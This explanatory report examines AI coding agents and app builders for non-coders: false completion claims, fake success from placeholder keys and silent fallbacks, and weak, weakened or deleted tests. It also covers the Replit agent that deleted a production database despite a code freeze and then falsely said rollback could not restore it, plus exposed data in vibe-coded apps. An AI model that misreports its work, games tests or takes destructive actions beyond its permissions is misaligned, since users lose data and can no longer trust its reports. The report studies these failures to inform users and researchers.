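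Four of the nine said that code worked or had passed a check when the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. In another, a model called Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated, with every citation leading to a source. Qwen3.6 had just received feedback showing scores of 5 out of 100 on both test cases and no matching citations.

All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The record did not contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a reader who can't check the work should trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

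A completion claim can also pass this test when the product is poor. Of the projects that started from nothing, 23 ended with a report that claimed completion, and the record contradicted six of those claims. Only three of the 50 products from these projects scored above 50 out of 100 on cases the coding agents had not seen, so at least 14 of the 17 uncontradicted claims described products that scored 50 or less. Wang and colleagues did not count these low scores as misreporting, because an agent can truthfully describe the tests it ran without knowing how the product will perform on other tests.

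The software that coding agents produce can also misreport its results. Wang and colleagues examined 33 runs in which a coding agent had delivered an extension to an existing AI agent. In 13 of them, the extended agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted.

The rate of misreporting can be much lower on easier tasks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents programs of about 100 lines, with clearly stated changes to make, and then ran tests the agents had not seen. He counted a claim of completion as an over-claim if fewer than half of those hidden tests passed. Of 209 claims, 11 (about 5%) were over-claims. The two agents whose commands he could read had run tests before their final message in all 288 steps.

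All 11 over-claims that Dhuri found came from one agent, Codex CLI, when it was following a page of project rules. It had read one rule as requiring an extra safeguard that the task did not ask for, which made the hidden tests fail. It had accurately reported that its own tests passed. If faithfulness is judged against the work record, these over-claims might not count as unfaithful, but a customer who received the wrong behaviour would still be dissatisfied.

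### Whether the agent meant it

Counting these claims does not require establishing that an agent intended to deceive. In OverclaimBench, a claim to have read a file is false if the record shows that the agent never opened it, regardless of why the model made the claim. Transluce's judge likewise considered what the user would come to believe, not whether the agent had lied on purpose.

Suppose the clinic manager publishes the booking app because she read in the agent's report that only staff can see the appointments. If that is false, her patients' details are equally exposed whether the agent misread a test or invented one.

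Intent matters more when model developers try to work out why false reports occur and how to prevent them. In Transluce's severity rating, the judge could treat signs of deliberate deception as flagrant conduct, and it did not rate a case as severe if the agent seemed to have made an honest mistake.

### When the reader cannot object

All the figures from real use come from people who work with code. SWE-chat consists of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs, and the other sessions in Tang and colleagues' data also come from public code projects. OverclaimBench, *AgentSWE* and Dhuri's experiment had no human customer. None of these researchers measured how often an app builder gives a non-coder a false report.

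The rate could be lower or higher. Many requests to an app builder are small and have a visible result, and Dhuri found few false claims of completion on small, well-defined tasks. But an agent that spends hours on a request, or reviews a whole app for security problems before publication, does work more like the tasks in OverclaimBench.

The larger difference is in what happens after a false claim. Developers exposed every case in Yang and colleagues' taxonomy by challenging the agent. Some of those challenges took no technical knowledge, as when the agent miscounted the to-do list and the developer asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" The clinic manager could catch an error like that, as the teacher did with the school-trips app, and she could report that the confirmation emails still do not arrive.

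She would find it much harder to check a report that production was "deployed and healthy" or that a code check was "All clean". The developers who disproved claims like these looked at logs, version numbers or the full output of a tool. An app builder may show her some of this, but she would have to recognize that the version in the health check was old and know why that mattered.

She may also find it harder to get the problem fixed. After one failed repair, a developer told the agent that they had rebuilt the program and tried it with a new saved state, which gave the agent a specific failure to investigate. Another offered to move the session to a Windows computer, because the fault occurred only there. The manager can describe what she sees on the screen, but she often can't narrow down the cause, so the median of three further turns may be fewer than she would need.

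If she never objects, the false claim may also affect later work. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent starting a new session on a project relies on records of what earlier sessions did. They did not track claims across sessions, so how often this causes trouble is unknown. At the clinic, an early report might wrongly record that the app checks every visitor's permission before showing appointments. If the manager asked for a page of treatment notes months later, the agent could build it assuming the check exists.

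## How can an app look finished and tested when it is not?

An app can mislead its user even when the agent's work report is accurate. The physiotherapy clinic's agent may truthfully report that it has written the code for confirmation emails, even if that code shows "Confirmation sent" when no email has gone out. This is an example of fake success, which is any result that looks like working software but isn't, whatever the cause or intent.

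DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 apps with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers kept changing and extending the apps, recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns, such as wrong business rules, failed connections to outside services and hidden errors. They did not publish how often each pattern occurred, and their results date from November 2025, so their examples are better evidence of how apps go wrong than of how often today's apps do.

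### Screens with nothing behind them

While an agent is laying out a page, it often invents some data to put on it. This is sensible at first, since an empty page is hard to judge. The trouble starts if the sample data stays:

```
to get today's appointments:
    # connect the database later
    return "09:00 Jane Smith", "10:00 John Doe", "11:30 Ann Lee"
```

This code returns the same three invented patients whenever the staff page loads the day's appointments. The line that starts with # is a note for programmers, which the computer ignores and the manager never sees. She could catch the fault by making a booking and looking for it in the list, but invented monthly totals would be much harder to recognise.

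A button can be just as empty:

```
when someone clicks "Cancel appointment":
    show "Your appointment is cancelled"
```

In a therapist's booking app, clicking the button to cancel an appointment may only display a message. The appointment stays in the database, and the therapist waits for a patient who isn't coming. In other cases, the agent draws the button but attaches no code to it, so clicking it does nothing.

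In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025), a talk published by AI Engineer, Michele Catasta of Replit calls features that look finished but don't work "painted doors". He said that Replit's internal evaluations had found more than 30% of individual features broken when the agent first connected them, and that almost every app had at least one broken feature. He gave no sample size. The figure describes apps before the agent had tested and repaired them, so customers should encounter fewer.

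More recent agents still leave gaps. *Partial Routing* (2026) tested agents on 15 apps based on requests from Replit users, and another agent checked the apps in a browser. The average scores were about 73 to 88, presumably out of 100.

### Errors that nobody sees

Most apps rely on outside services to send emails, take payments or generate text. To use one, an app needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. Only the customer can supply it, and an agent that doesn't ask for it may write a placeholder:

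```
email_key = "YOUR-KEY-HERE"
send_email(email_key, patient, "Your appointment is confirmed")
```

The email service will reject this key every time. If the app then stopped with an error message, the manager would at least know that something was wrong. But agents often add code that catches the error:

```
try:
    send_email(email_key, patient, "Your appointment is confirmed")
if that fails:
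    write the error in the developer console
show "Confirmation sent"
```

The "try" line makes the computer attempt the next step and carry on if it fails. The error goes to the developer console, a browser panel that few non-programmers open, and the last line runs whether or not the step worked. Programmers call this swallowing the error. In one DAPLab example, a journal app swallowed an error while producing an AI summary of the user's entry, and the screen stayed on "Generating…" indefinitely.

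Another example from the same app was more misleading. The agent had used a placeholder key for the AI service, so every request for a summary failed. Whatever the user had written, the app then displayed a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day". This is a silent fallback, code that substitutes invented or default output when the real operation fails, without telling anyone. In the clinic's app, one might look like this:

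```
try:
    times = free times from the therapists' calendar
if that fails:
    times = 09:00, 10:00, 11:00
show times
```

When the calendar is down, the page looks exactly the same but shows patients three times that may already be taken instead of the real free times. The manager could test the page all morning while the calendar was working and never see this happen.

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he constantly sees Claude Code, Codex and Copilot write fallbacks, which are simpler methods that run if the first one fails. He asked Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic, using a method that finds clusters of related pages. He writes that agents given such a task usually add a fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone looking at the finished groups might not know which method had produced them. Goedecke's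 evidence is his own experience, but he can read the code and delete the fallback, while the clinic manager can do neither.

Some code never attempts the real operation, and simply contains the answer:

```
is this person a member of staff?
    return yes
```

While building a staff page, an agent might write temporary code that skips the login. Until that code is replaced, anyone can open the page, which is one way apps expose their data.

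DAPLab is right that code which hides its errors removes the warning a non-coder would be most likely to notice. But it draws too sharp a contrast between these silent faults and traditional bugs, which it describes as visible. Programmers have always written bugs that leave no trace, and one of DAPLab's own examples, a calendar that shows every day in a single vertical line, is easy to see.

### When a fallback is good engineering

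Well-made software has many fallbacks. Replit's testing agent, for example, normally operates an app through code and uses screenshots, which are slower and more expensive, only when nothing else works. A screenshot still shows the real app, so the test result is genuine. Similarly, if the clinic's text-message service is down, emailing the reminder is a good fallback because the patient still gets it.

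A fallback is deceptive when its output passes for the real thing and nobody learns of the switch. A fallback for the calendar could avoid this:

```
try:
    times = free times from the therapists' calendar
    show times
if that fails:
    alert the clinic
    show "Online booking is down. Please call us."
```

This version makes a worse impression in a demonstration, but patients can act on what it tells them.

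Whether a fallback is acceptable also depends on what the software is for. Goedecke mentions a spam detector that falls back to a basic keyword check. For a company that mainly wants less spam, this may be better than no filter. But if someone is testing whether the new detector works, the fallback ruins the test, because the results may come from the keyword check.

A user could ask the agent to record every error and every use of a fallback, but agents often don't follow such requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,550 sets of changes by agents and found that agents failed to follow 67% of constructive requests about logging, which means having software record what it does. People rarely made such requests, so the figure comes from a small part of the data.

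### Programs that run and give wrong answers

An app can also apply the wrong rule even when its parts are connected correctly. In another DAPLab example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent might instead take 10% off each item over $40. For a single $50 item, both versions charge $45, so a quick test with that order would miss the mistake. For two $30 items, the customer should pay $54, but the agent's version charges $60.

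In the building industry, lives depend on rules of this kind. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested how well AI models turn those rules into software for people who do not program. An AI model wrote 150 requests for safety tools in the voices of three invented characters: a safety manager who used technical terms and cited regulations, a hurried foreman who used slang, and a worker who was vague and left out important figures, as in "Is this guardrail strong enough if I lean on it?"

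Uddin gave each request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran all 450 short programs they produced. Another AI model then judged whether each program followed the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Of the 450 programs, 384 (85.3%) ran without crashing, and 174 of those (45.3%) had faulty safety logic.

One program checked whether scaffold planks would hold two men. It assumed the men weighed 360 pounds together and the planks could bear 500, and reported that the planks were safe. The regulations require a scaffold to bear four times the intended load, which would be 1,440 pounds. Another program approved a trench ten feet deep in ordinary soil without protection against collapse, although the rules require protection from a depth of five feet unless the trench is in stable rock.

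The guardrail program got the right answer by luck. It used made-up values for the rail's strength (500 newtons) and the worker's weight (70 kilograms), and concluded that the rail was too weak for him. The rail was too weak, but because the legal minimum is 890 newtons regardless of the worker's weight. The program never checked that minimum, and would have approved the same rail for anyone under about 51 kilograms. The 45.3% therefore includes some programs whose answer happened to be right in the one case they ran.

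The rate probably does not apply to today's app builders. All three models were small and are now old, and each had one attempt with no chance to test its work. Uddin also told them to fill in missing values with realistic test figures and not to ask the user for input. Partly as a result, programs used invented site data in 64.7% of the safety manager's cases and 87.3% of the worker's. The AI judge graded the programs without the text of the regulations. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 programs and largely agreed with it, but neither was a safety specialist.

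The fact that a program runs smoothly is poor evidence that its answers are right. Of the models compared, GPT-4o mini wrote programs that ran most often (94.7%), but 56.3% of those that ran were wrong, which was also the highest rate. Getting a similar result several times is not much better evidence. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 attempted each of 50 coding tasks five times, and on 19 of them it submitted a confident-looking but wrong solution every time.

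### What "all tests passed" proves

A test passes when the app's outcome matches the one that a person or an agent wrote down as expected. How much passing tests prove depends on which parts of the app they ran and whether the expected outcomes were right.

Some apps have no tests. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) looked for test files in 335 public projects whose owners described them as vibe-coded, and found some in 52.8%. The rate was not significantly different, at 57.0%, in a control group of projects similar in age, size, popularity and programming language. Among the most popular projects, it was around 90%. Vibe-coded projects may therefore lack tests mainly because they are small and little known.

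Tests are becoming more common in vibe-coded projects. Of those that began in October or November 2026, 72.2% had some. But overall, only 40% of projects written mainly in JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages for web apps, had tests. Hora and colleagues did not assess whether the tests were any good.

Even when an app has tests, they may not run the code that has just changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined 4,387 proposals in which agents changed working code, and found that 50.4% neither added nor changed tests. Older tests might still have covered the new code, so the researchers ran the tests for 1,877 of the proposals that developers had accepted. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python.

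The tests that agents wrote often missed their own changes. Only 23 of 64 Java proposals and 136 of 605 Python proposals included tests that increased the share of new lines run during testing. In some of the other Java proposals, existing tests already ran every new line. In most of the other Python proposals, the agent's new tests ran code other than the new lines.

Tests reached error-handling code least often. They missed 81% of the new error-handling lines in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Silent fallbacks and swallowed errors are in this part of the code, so an app can pass all its tests without any test triggering a fallback.

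Tests may also check only what the app should do, not what it should prevent. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 170 confirmed cases of hidden security failures in agents' code. Many arose because the agent left out a protection the task called for.

### Tests that replace the real thing

A test of the clinic's emails should not send a real email to a real patient every time it runs. Programmers therefore use a mock, which only returns prepared answers:

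```
replace the email service with a mock that always answers "sent"
book an appointment for a test patient
expect the screen to show "Confirmation sent"
```

This test is fast and gives the same result every time. It can show that the booking page responds correctly when an email has gone out. But it would also pass with a placeholder key, because the mock accepts any key. A report that the email tests passed would then be true even though no patient would get an email.

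Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, compared how often agents and people use mocks. They analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 public projects. Agents added new mocks in 36% of the commits in which they added or changed tests, compared with 26% of other test commits. Agents also worked on tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of the others.

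These numbers do not show that agents use too many mocks or write worse tests. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "fake" and "stub" in the names used in the code, which cannot show whether a mock was a sensible choice, and they did not assess test quality. Commits with no sign of an agent may also contain AI-generated code that a person saved under their own name.

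Much of the gap may come from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same project. Where agents had done little, the typical rates were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference they rated as negligible. Where agents had done more, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they rated as a small effect.

How a test uses a mock matters more than whether it has one. A good test checks what the app sent to the mock, for instance that the email had the right address and time. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) studied faulty tests written by three coding agents, all running on DeepSeek models. Most of the failures (67% in Java and 82% in Python) involved these checks, which the agents had often left out.

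Project owners can give agents rules about mocks, but agents may not follow them. The instructions for browser-use, a public software project, forbid mocks except as stand-ins for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits there in which agents had added mocks, and two of them did not seem to fall under the exception.

### Tests written to fit the code

An agent that writes tests after the code may take the expected outcomes from what the code already does. Suppose the clinic's app refuses a second booking only when it starts at exactly the same time as the first. With a patient booked from 10:00 to 10:30, it would accept another for the same therapist at 10:15. An agent that reads this code might write:

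```
book 10:00 to 10:30
book 10:15 to 10:45
expect both bookings to succeed
```

The test passes because it checks for the result that the faulty rule produces. If another agent later corrects the rule, the test will fail, and that agent may conclude that its correction was the mistake.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a language model enforce a fault instead of revealing it. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three large scientific and data-analysis projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest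 gave the same result on both versions.

The experiment's setup made this outcome likely, because the model saw the code before and after the change with no separate explanation of what the change was for, and it revised each test for up to six rounds to make it pass. An app builder's agent does have the customer's request, but the request for the clinic's booking page didn't say what should happen when two patients pick the same time. On such points, the agent may have little to go on besides its own code.

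One precaution is to write the expected outcomes from the requirement before looking at the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five language models did this for ten real bugs without seeing any code, and their outcomes matched the requirement more closely than they matched the software. Ten bugs are too few to show how reliable the method is.

Agents can also weaken a test that fails:

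```
before:  expect the second booking to be refused
after:   expect the server to give some response
```

Both versions appear in the list of tests under the same name, and the second passes no matter what the server does. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues looked for problems like this in 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects (*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, 2026). In 75 of the runs (11.1%), the final tests included a check that Codex had weakened until it no longer served its purpose, or one that accepted incorrect behaviour. Sometimes Codex had already recognised the behaviour as incorrect.

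Deleting a failing test removes the failure from the test results. Dipongkor and colleagues examined Java proposals where agents' tests brought no improvement although some new lines were still untested. In these proposals, they counted 82 deleted tests and 31 new ones. Some deletions are legitimate, such as removing a test for a feature that no longer exists. A user who sees only "all tests passed" cannot tell whether any tests were deleted or whether the deletions were legitimate.

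### Breaking the app on purpose

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes a small change to the code that should break something, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has caught the planted fault. If they all pass, they would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. The tool then undoes the change and tries another. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests caught.

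Take the clinic's double-booking rule, this time written correctly:

```
for each old booking:
    if it has the same therapist
    and it is not cancelled
    and the new booking starts before the old one ends
    and the new booking ends after the old one starts:
        refuse the new booking and stop
save the new booking
```

Maria, one of the therapists, has a patient from 10:00 to 10:30. The agent has written two tests. The first tries to book Maria from 10:00 to 10:30 again and expects a refusal. The second books her from 14:00 to 14:30 and expects to find the appointment in the day's list. Both pass, and between them they run every line of the rule. Now suppose a tool plants eight faults, one at a time:

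| Planted fault | What would go wrong | Caught by the two tests? | Caught after four more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | Any double booking goes through | Yes | Yes |
| Turn "starts before" into "starts after" | Overlapping bookings go through, and later free times do not | Yes | Yes |
| Never save | Accepted bookings disappear | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore which therapist it is | Tom cannot see a patient while Maria has one | No | Yes |
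| Count cancelled bookings | Cancelled times stay blocked | No | Yes |
| Compare only the starting times | Someone can book 10:15 to 10:45 | No | Yes |
| Treat a start at 10:30 as an overlap | Nobody can book Maria straight after her patient | No | Yes |
| Treat an end at 10:00 as an overlap | Nobody can book Maria straight before her patient | No | No |

The two tests catch three of the eight faults, a mutation score of 37.5%. This is why coverage, the share of lines that tests run, is a weak measure by itself. *Exploring the Combination of Test Generation and Test Amplification for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which coverage was not strongly associated with finding more faults. The mutation score is a better guide. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that earlier studies found it a useful indicator of how well tests detect real faults.

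The agent could use the missed faults to write four more tests: Tom at 10:00 (accept), Maria at a time another patient has cancelled (accept), Maria from 10:15 to 10:45 (refuse) and Maria from 10:30 to 11:00 (accept). These would raise the score to seven out of eight, or 87.5%. A seventh test, booking Maria from 9:30 to 10:00, would catch the last fault.

Pasternak and colleagues used this method to compare agents with people. They removed the developers' tests from 240 public projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. On average, each agent's tests caught more planted faults than the developers' tests. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex only matched the developers. The code was already working when the agents wrote their tests, so the result does not show how well they test new code they write themselves.

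The number of tests was a poor guide to their quality. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as the developers had, but each of its tests covered only 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a developer's. When Pasternak and colleagues emptied the functions in each project so that they did nothing, some tests still passed. An app with 200 passing tests may therefore be less thoroughly tested than one with 50.

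Even a perfect mutation score shows only that the tests would catch small changes to the existing code. If the agent never wrote the rule that one therapist works alternate Fridays, there is no line to change, so no planted fault will reveal the omission. The double-booking rule above also has a weakness that all seven tests would miss. If two patients press the button at the same moment, the app may check both requests before saving either, find no conflict and save both. A test has to send two requests at once to find this fault, which the agent can fix by having the database itself refuse overlapping bookings.

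## What harm has been recorded?

Agents have destroyed data that their users needed, and apps have exposed data about third parties. Reports of exposed data are far more common, but in the best-known case, Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025.

### The Replit incident in order

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for people who sell software by subscription. On 12 July he blogged that he had built a prototype on Replit in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and had spent more than $600 on top of his $25 monthly plan. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the project as a front end for a database of business contacts.

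On 18 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent kept covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and had lied about a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. He had also told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing without his permission. When he returned to the project, he found that the agent had deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

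Replit's rollback feature returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that rollbacks could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version of this one. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked, and he went back to building. The next day he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit and, by his account, the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

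Some retellings also claim that the agent tried to hide the deletion. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs says the agent wiped the database and then invented about 4,000 user accounts to hide the damage. But in The Register's account, Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and he mentioned the 4,000 fictional people separately, in a video about the agent's other errors. The Register does not say when the agent created them. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the only false statement it describes from after the deletion is the one about recovery.

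Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also acknowledged the trouble with the freeze in a post that Fortune quoted. His quoted posts do not mention the fake data or the unit test, so those complaints rest on Lemkin's account.

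### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the chat. The model reads such an instruction along with everything else before it chooses its next tool call, but the instruction alone cannot stop a bad call. A permission is more reliable because the product blocks any call that isn't permitted, whatever the model chooses.

According to SaaStr, the agent had permission to change the live data because the project used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had never imagined. Replit's main fix was to give each app separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. It also improved the restore feature, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and began work on a planning-only mode. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that a planning mode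 would enforce a freeze.

Lemkin got his data back, so the lasting damage was small. The damage could have been much worse if he had believed the agent about the rollback. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the claim. The manager of the physiotherapy clinic might believe it and spend a week phoning patients to rebuild a calendar she could have restored by pressing a button.

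### What the agent's confession is worth

When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the database, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and when he asked it to score the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", Fortune reported.

These answers are weak evidence of motive. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes a work report, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. Here, an angry customer was asking why the database was missing, and a remorseful story about panic fits that conversation well whether or not anything like panic affected the agent's choice. The confession was also wrong about how long Lemkin had been working with the agent, which was nine days, not months.

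Some of the agent's confession can be checked against the work record, which should show which commands the agent ran, whether earlier database queries had come back empty, as the agent reported, and whether the freeze was already in force. The record would not show panic, but SaaStr repeats that word, in quotation marks, in its own explanation of the deletion.

The agent's false statement about recovery may have been a mistake rather than deceit. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it may not have known what the feature could do. That does not explain why it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

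### How a working app can expose everyone's data

Lemkin could at least see that his data was gone. An app can expose data without any visible change on the screen, and the people harmed are often third parties.

In many of these apps, the page in a visitor's browser requests data straight from the database. The request includes a key that identifies the project. Any visitor can find this key in the page's code, which is normal and safe as long as the database has rules about who may see each record. Programmers call these rules row-level security. The clinic's rule might be:

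```
when someone requests appointments:
    if they are logged in as staff, send all of them
    if they are logged in as a patient, send only their own
    otherwise, send nothing
```

Suppose the agent never adds this rule. Every screen is still correct, because each page requests only the appointments it should display. The staff page requests today's appointments, and a patient's page requests only that patient's. But a stranger can copy the key, request all the appointments and receive every patient's name, phone number and reason for visiting. If the database also accepts changes from anyone, the stranger can alter or delete the appointments.

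The fault was already listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by May 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the entry, which covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and describes how anyone on the internet could read or change the database tables of sites built with it. The severity score is 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, but this objection does not address whether the databases were open.

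### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and message each other, became briefly famous in January 2026. Its founder announced that he hadn't written a single line of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the database key in the page's code. They used it to request the names and secret keys of three agents. The database sent the secret keys because it lacked row-level security, which would have made it return nothing or an error.

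Moltbook's whole database was open. It held 1.5 million keys, each of which would have let a stranger take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to accounts with other companies, such as OpenAI, so the fault also put unrelated services at risk. According to the database, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

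Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours later, after four rounds of repairs. The first two rounds protected the tables Wiz had pointed out. Wiz then found it could still rewrite any post on the site, and tested this by changing one. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. A founder who asked an agent to fix the leak and saw the first repair succeed could easily have stopped there.

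Wiz traces all this to a single database setting. Its report shows what a stranger could have taken or changed, but not whether anyone did. Wiz sells security products and gains customers from findings like these, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault.

### Apps that anyone could open

Some apps expose data more simply, because anyone with the web address can open them. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access announced that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web pages made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. These companies host customers' apps on their own web addresses by default, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those addresses together with other terms, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of a WIRED report.

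Many apps are meant to be public, so most of the 380,000 were not leaks. News reports give a smaller figure of about 5,000 but define it differently. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) gives it as the number of apps containing sensitive corporate data. PPC Land gives it as the number with almost no security, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. The Hacker News (2026), in an article promoting Red Access's full report, describes roughly 5,000 as looking corporate and more than 2,000 of those as holding sensitive data. About 2,000 is therefore the safer figure for apps that seemed to leak something private.

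Some of the data the apps seemed to leak was very private. Red Access found conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Axios itself opened several exposed apps, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations.

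It is hard to know how much of this data was real. An outsider could easily mistake sample data left in an app by an agent for a leak. PPC Land reports that WIRED could not be certain the data it saw was genuine, and Base44's parent company, Wix, argued that two of the examples were test sites or contained AI-generated data. But Red Access says that, when contacted, the apparent owners of a few dozen apps confirmed that data had been exposed.

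The companies replied mainly that their customers had chosen these settings. Masad said that public apps are expected to be accessible, and that a user can make an app private with one click. But Axios reports that, according to the researchers, some of the tools made apps public by default, so users who never opened the settings page had not chosen to make their apps public.

On 10 November the security company Claroc reported finding 35,578 apps made with Grok's Build mode that anyone could open without logging in. Many were harmless, but one held an intensive care patient's clinical briefing, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026).

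An owner can find out that her app is open to everyone by logging out, but that won't show her whether its database is open. Scans have found many open databases. In September, Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) reported more than 16,000 cases of AI-built apps with open databases. In November, according to MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026), an organisation called Crissy Field published a scan of 159,041 Lovable apps. It found open databases behind 24,664 of them (15.5%), and their contents included passports and contracts.

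*Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that anyone could retrieve email addresses from 7,403 sites, just under 5% of those scanned. This may be a better guide to the harm than the number of open databases, since some of those hold information meant for the public, such as a restaurant's menu. Some of the email addresses may also have been contact details that the owners meant to publish.

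### An audit of 200 live apps

External scans can find only faults that are easy to test for on thousands of sites. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, June 2026) examined the code of a smaller number of apps.

Deng and colleagues began with 74,800 public projects on GitHub, a website where people share code, that contained traces of Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They removed very small and very large projects, those with little documentation, and tutorials. They counted a remaining project as vibe-coded only if AI had made its first commit, made at least 90% of all its commits, and written at least 90% of its lines. That left 9,041 projects, nearly all web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were live on the internet, and the team picked 200 of these at random.

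Two AI auditors each examined every app twice, with different instructions, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, 2,125 remained. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live app, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining flaw by hand and kept the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could use.

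Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the typical flawed app had six. Deng and colleagues rated 18% of the flaws as critical and another 47% as high in severity. The most common problem, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. This category includes missing database rules. One app, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information and also had a flaw that would have let an attacker take full control of its server.

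The researchers also read the code and its history to work out how each flaw had arisen:

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | Put text from outside into a page without first making it harmless |
| The agent designed the app for a demonstration | 174 | Kept secret login tokens in the browser, under "encryption" that anyone can undo |
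| A protection covered only part of the app | 110 | Added a key check for new functions but left 11 older ones open |
| A repair weakened a protection | 100 | Got past a login error by adding another way in, with a fixed password |
| The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | Made backups of user data, which the user then published along with the code |
| Temporary code stayed in the app | 50 | Logged people in without checking their password "for now" |
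| The agent relied on something that does not exist | 13 | Called an imaginary encryption function, while other code hid the failure |
| The instructions were unsafe | 9 | Followed a project guide that said to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting code |

More than half of the flaws came from rules that nobody had stated. A professional might have included them in the request, but the clinic manager cannot ask for row-level security if she has never heard of it. The 100 flaws that came from repairs are especially hard for her to notice. If she complains that she can't log in and the agent responds by weakening the login, she can see that her problem is fixed but not that the login is less secure.

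Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different request would have helped. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, and giving the agent written security instructions worked almost as well. Asking the agent to review its own changes made little difference (23.8%). A detailed request full of technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement.

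So a non-coder can lower the risk with a few plain words, and has no reason to imitate a programmer's style. But none of the variations prevented every flaw. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent recognised the danger but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a recommendation or a code comment instead of a fix.

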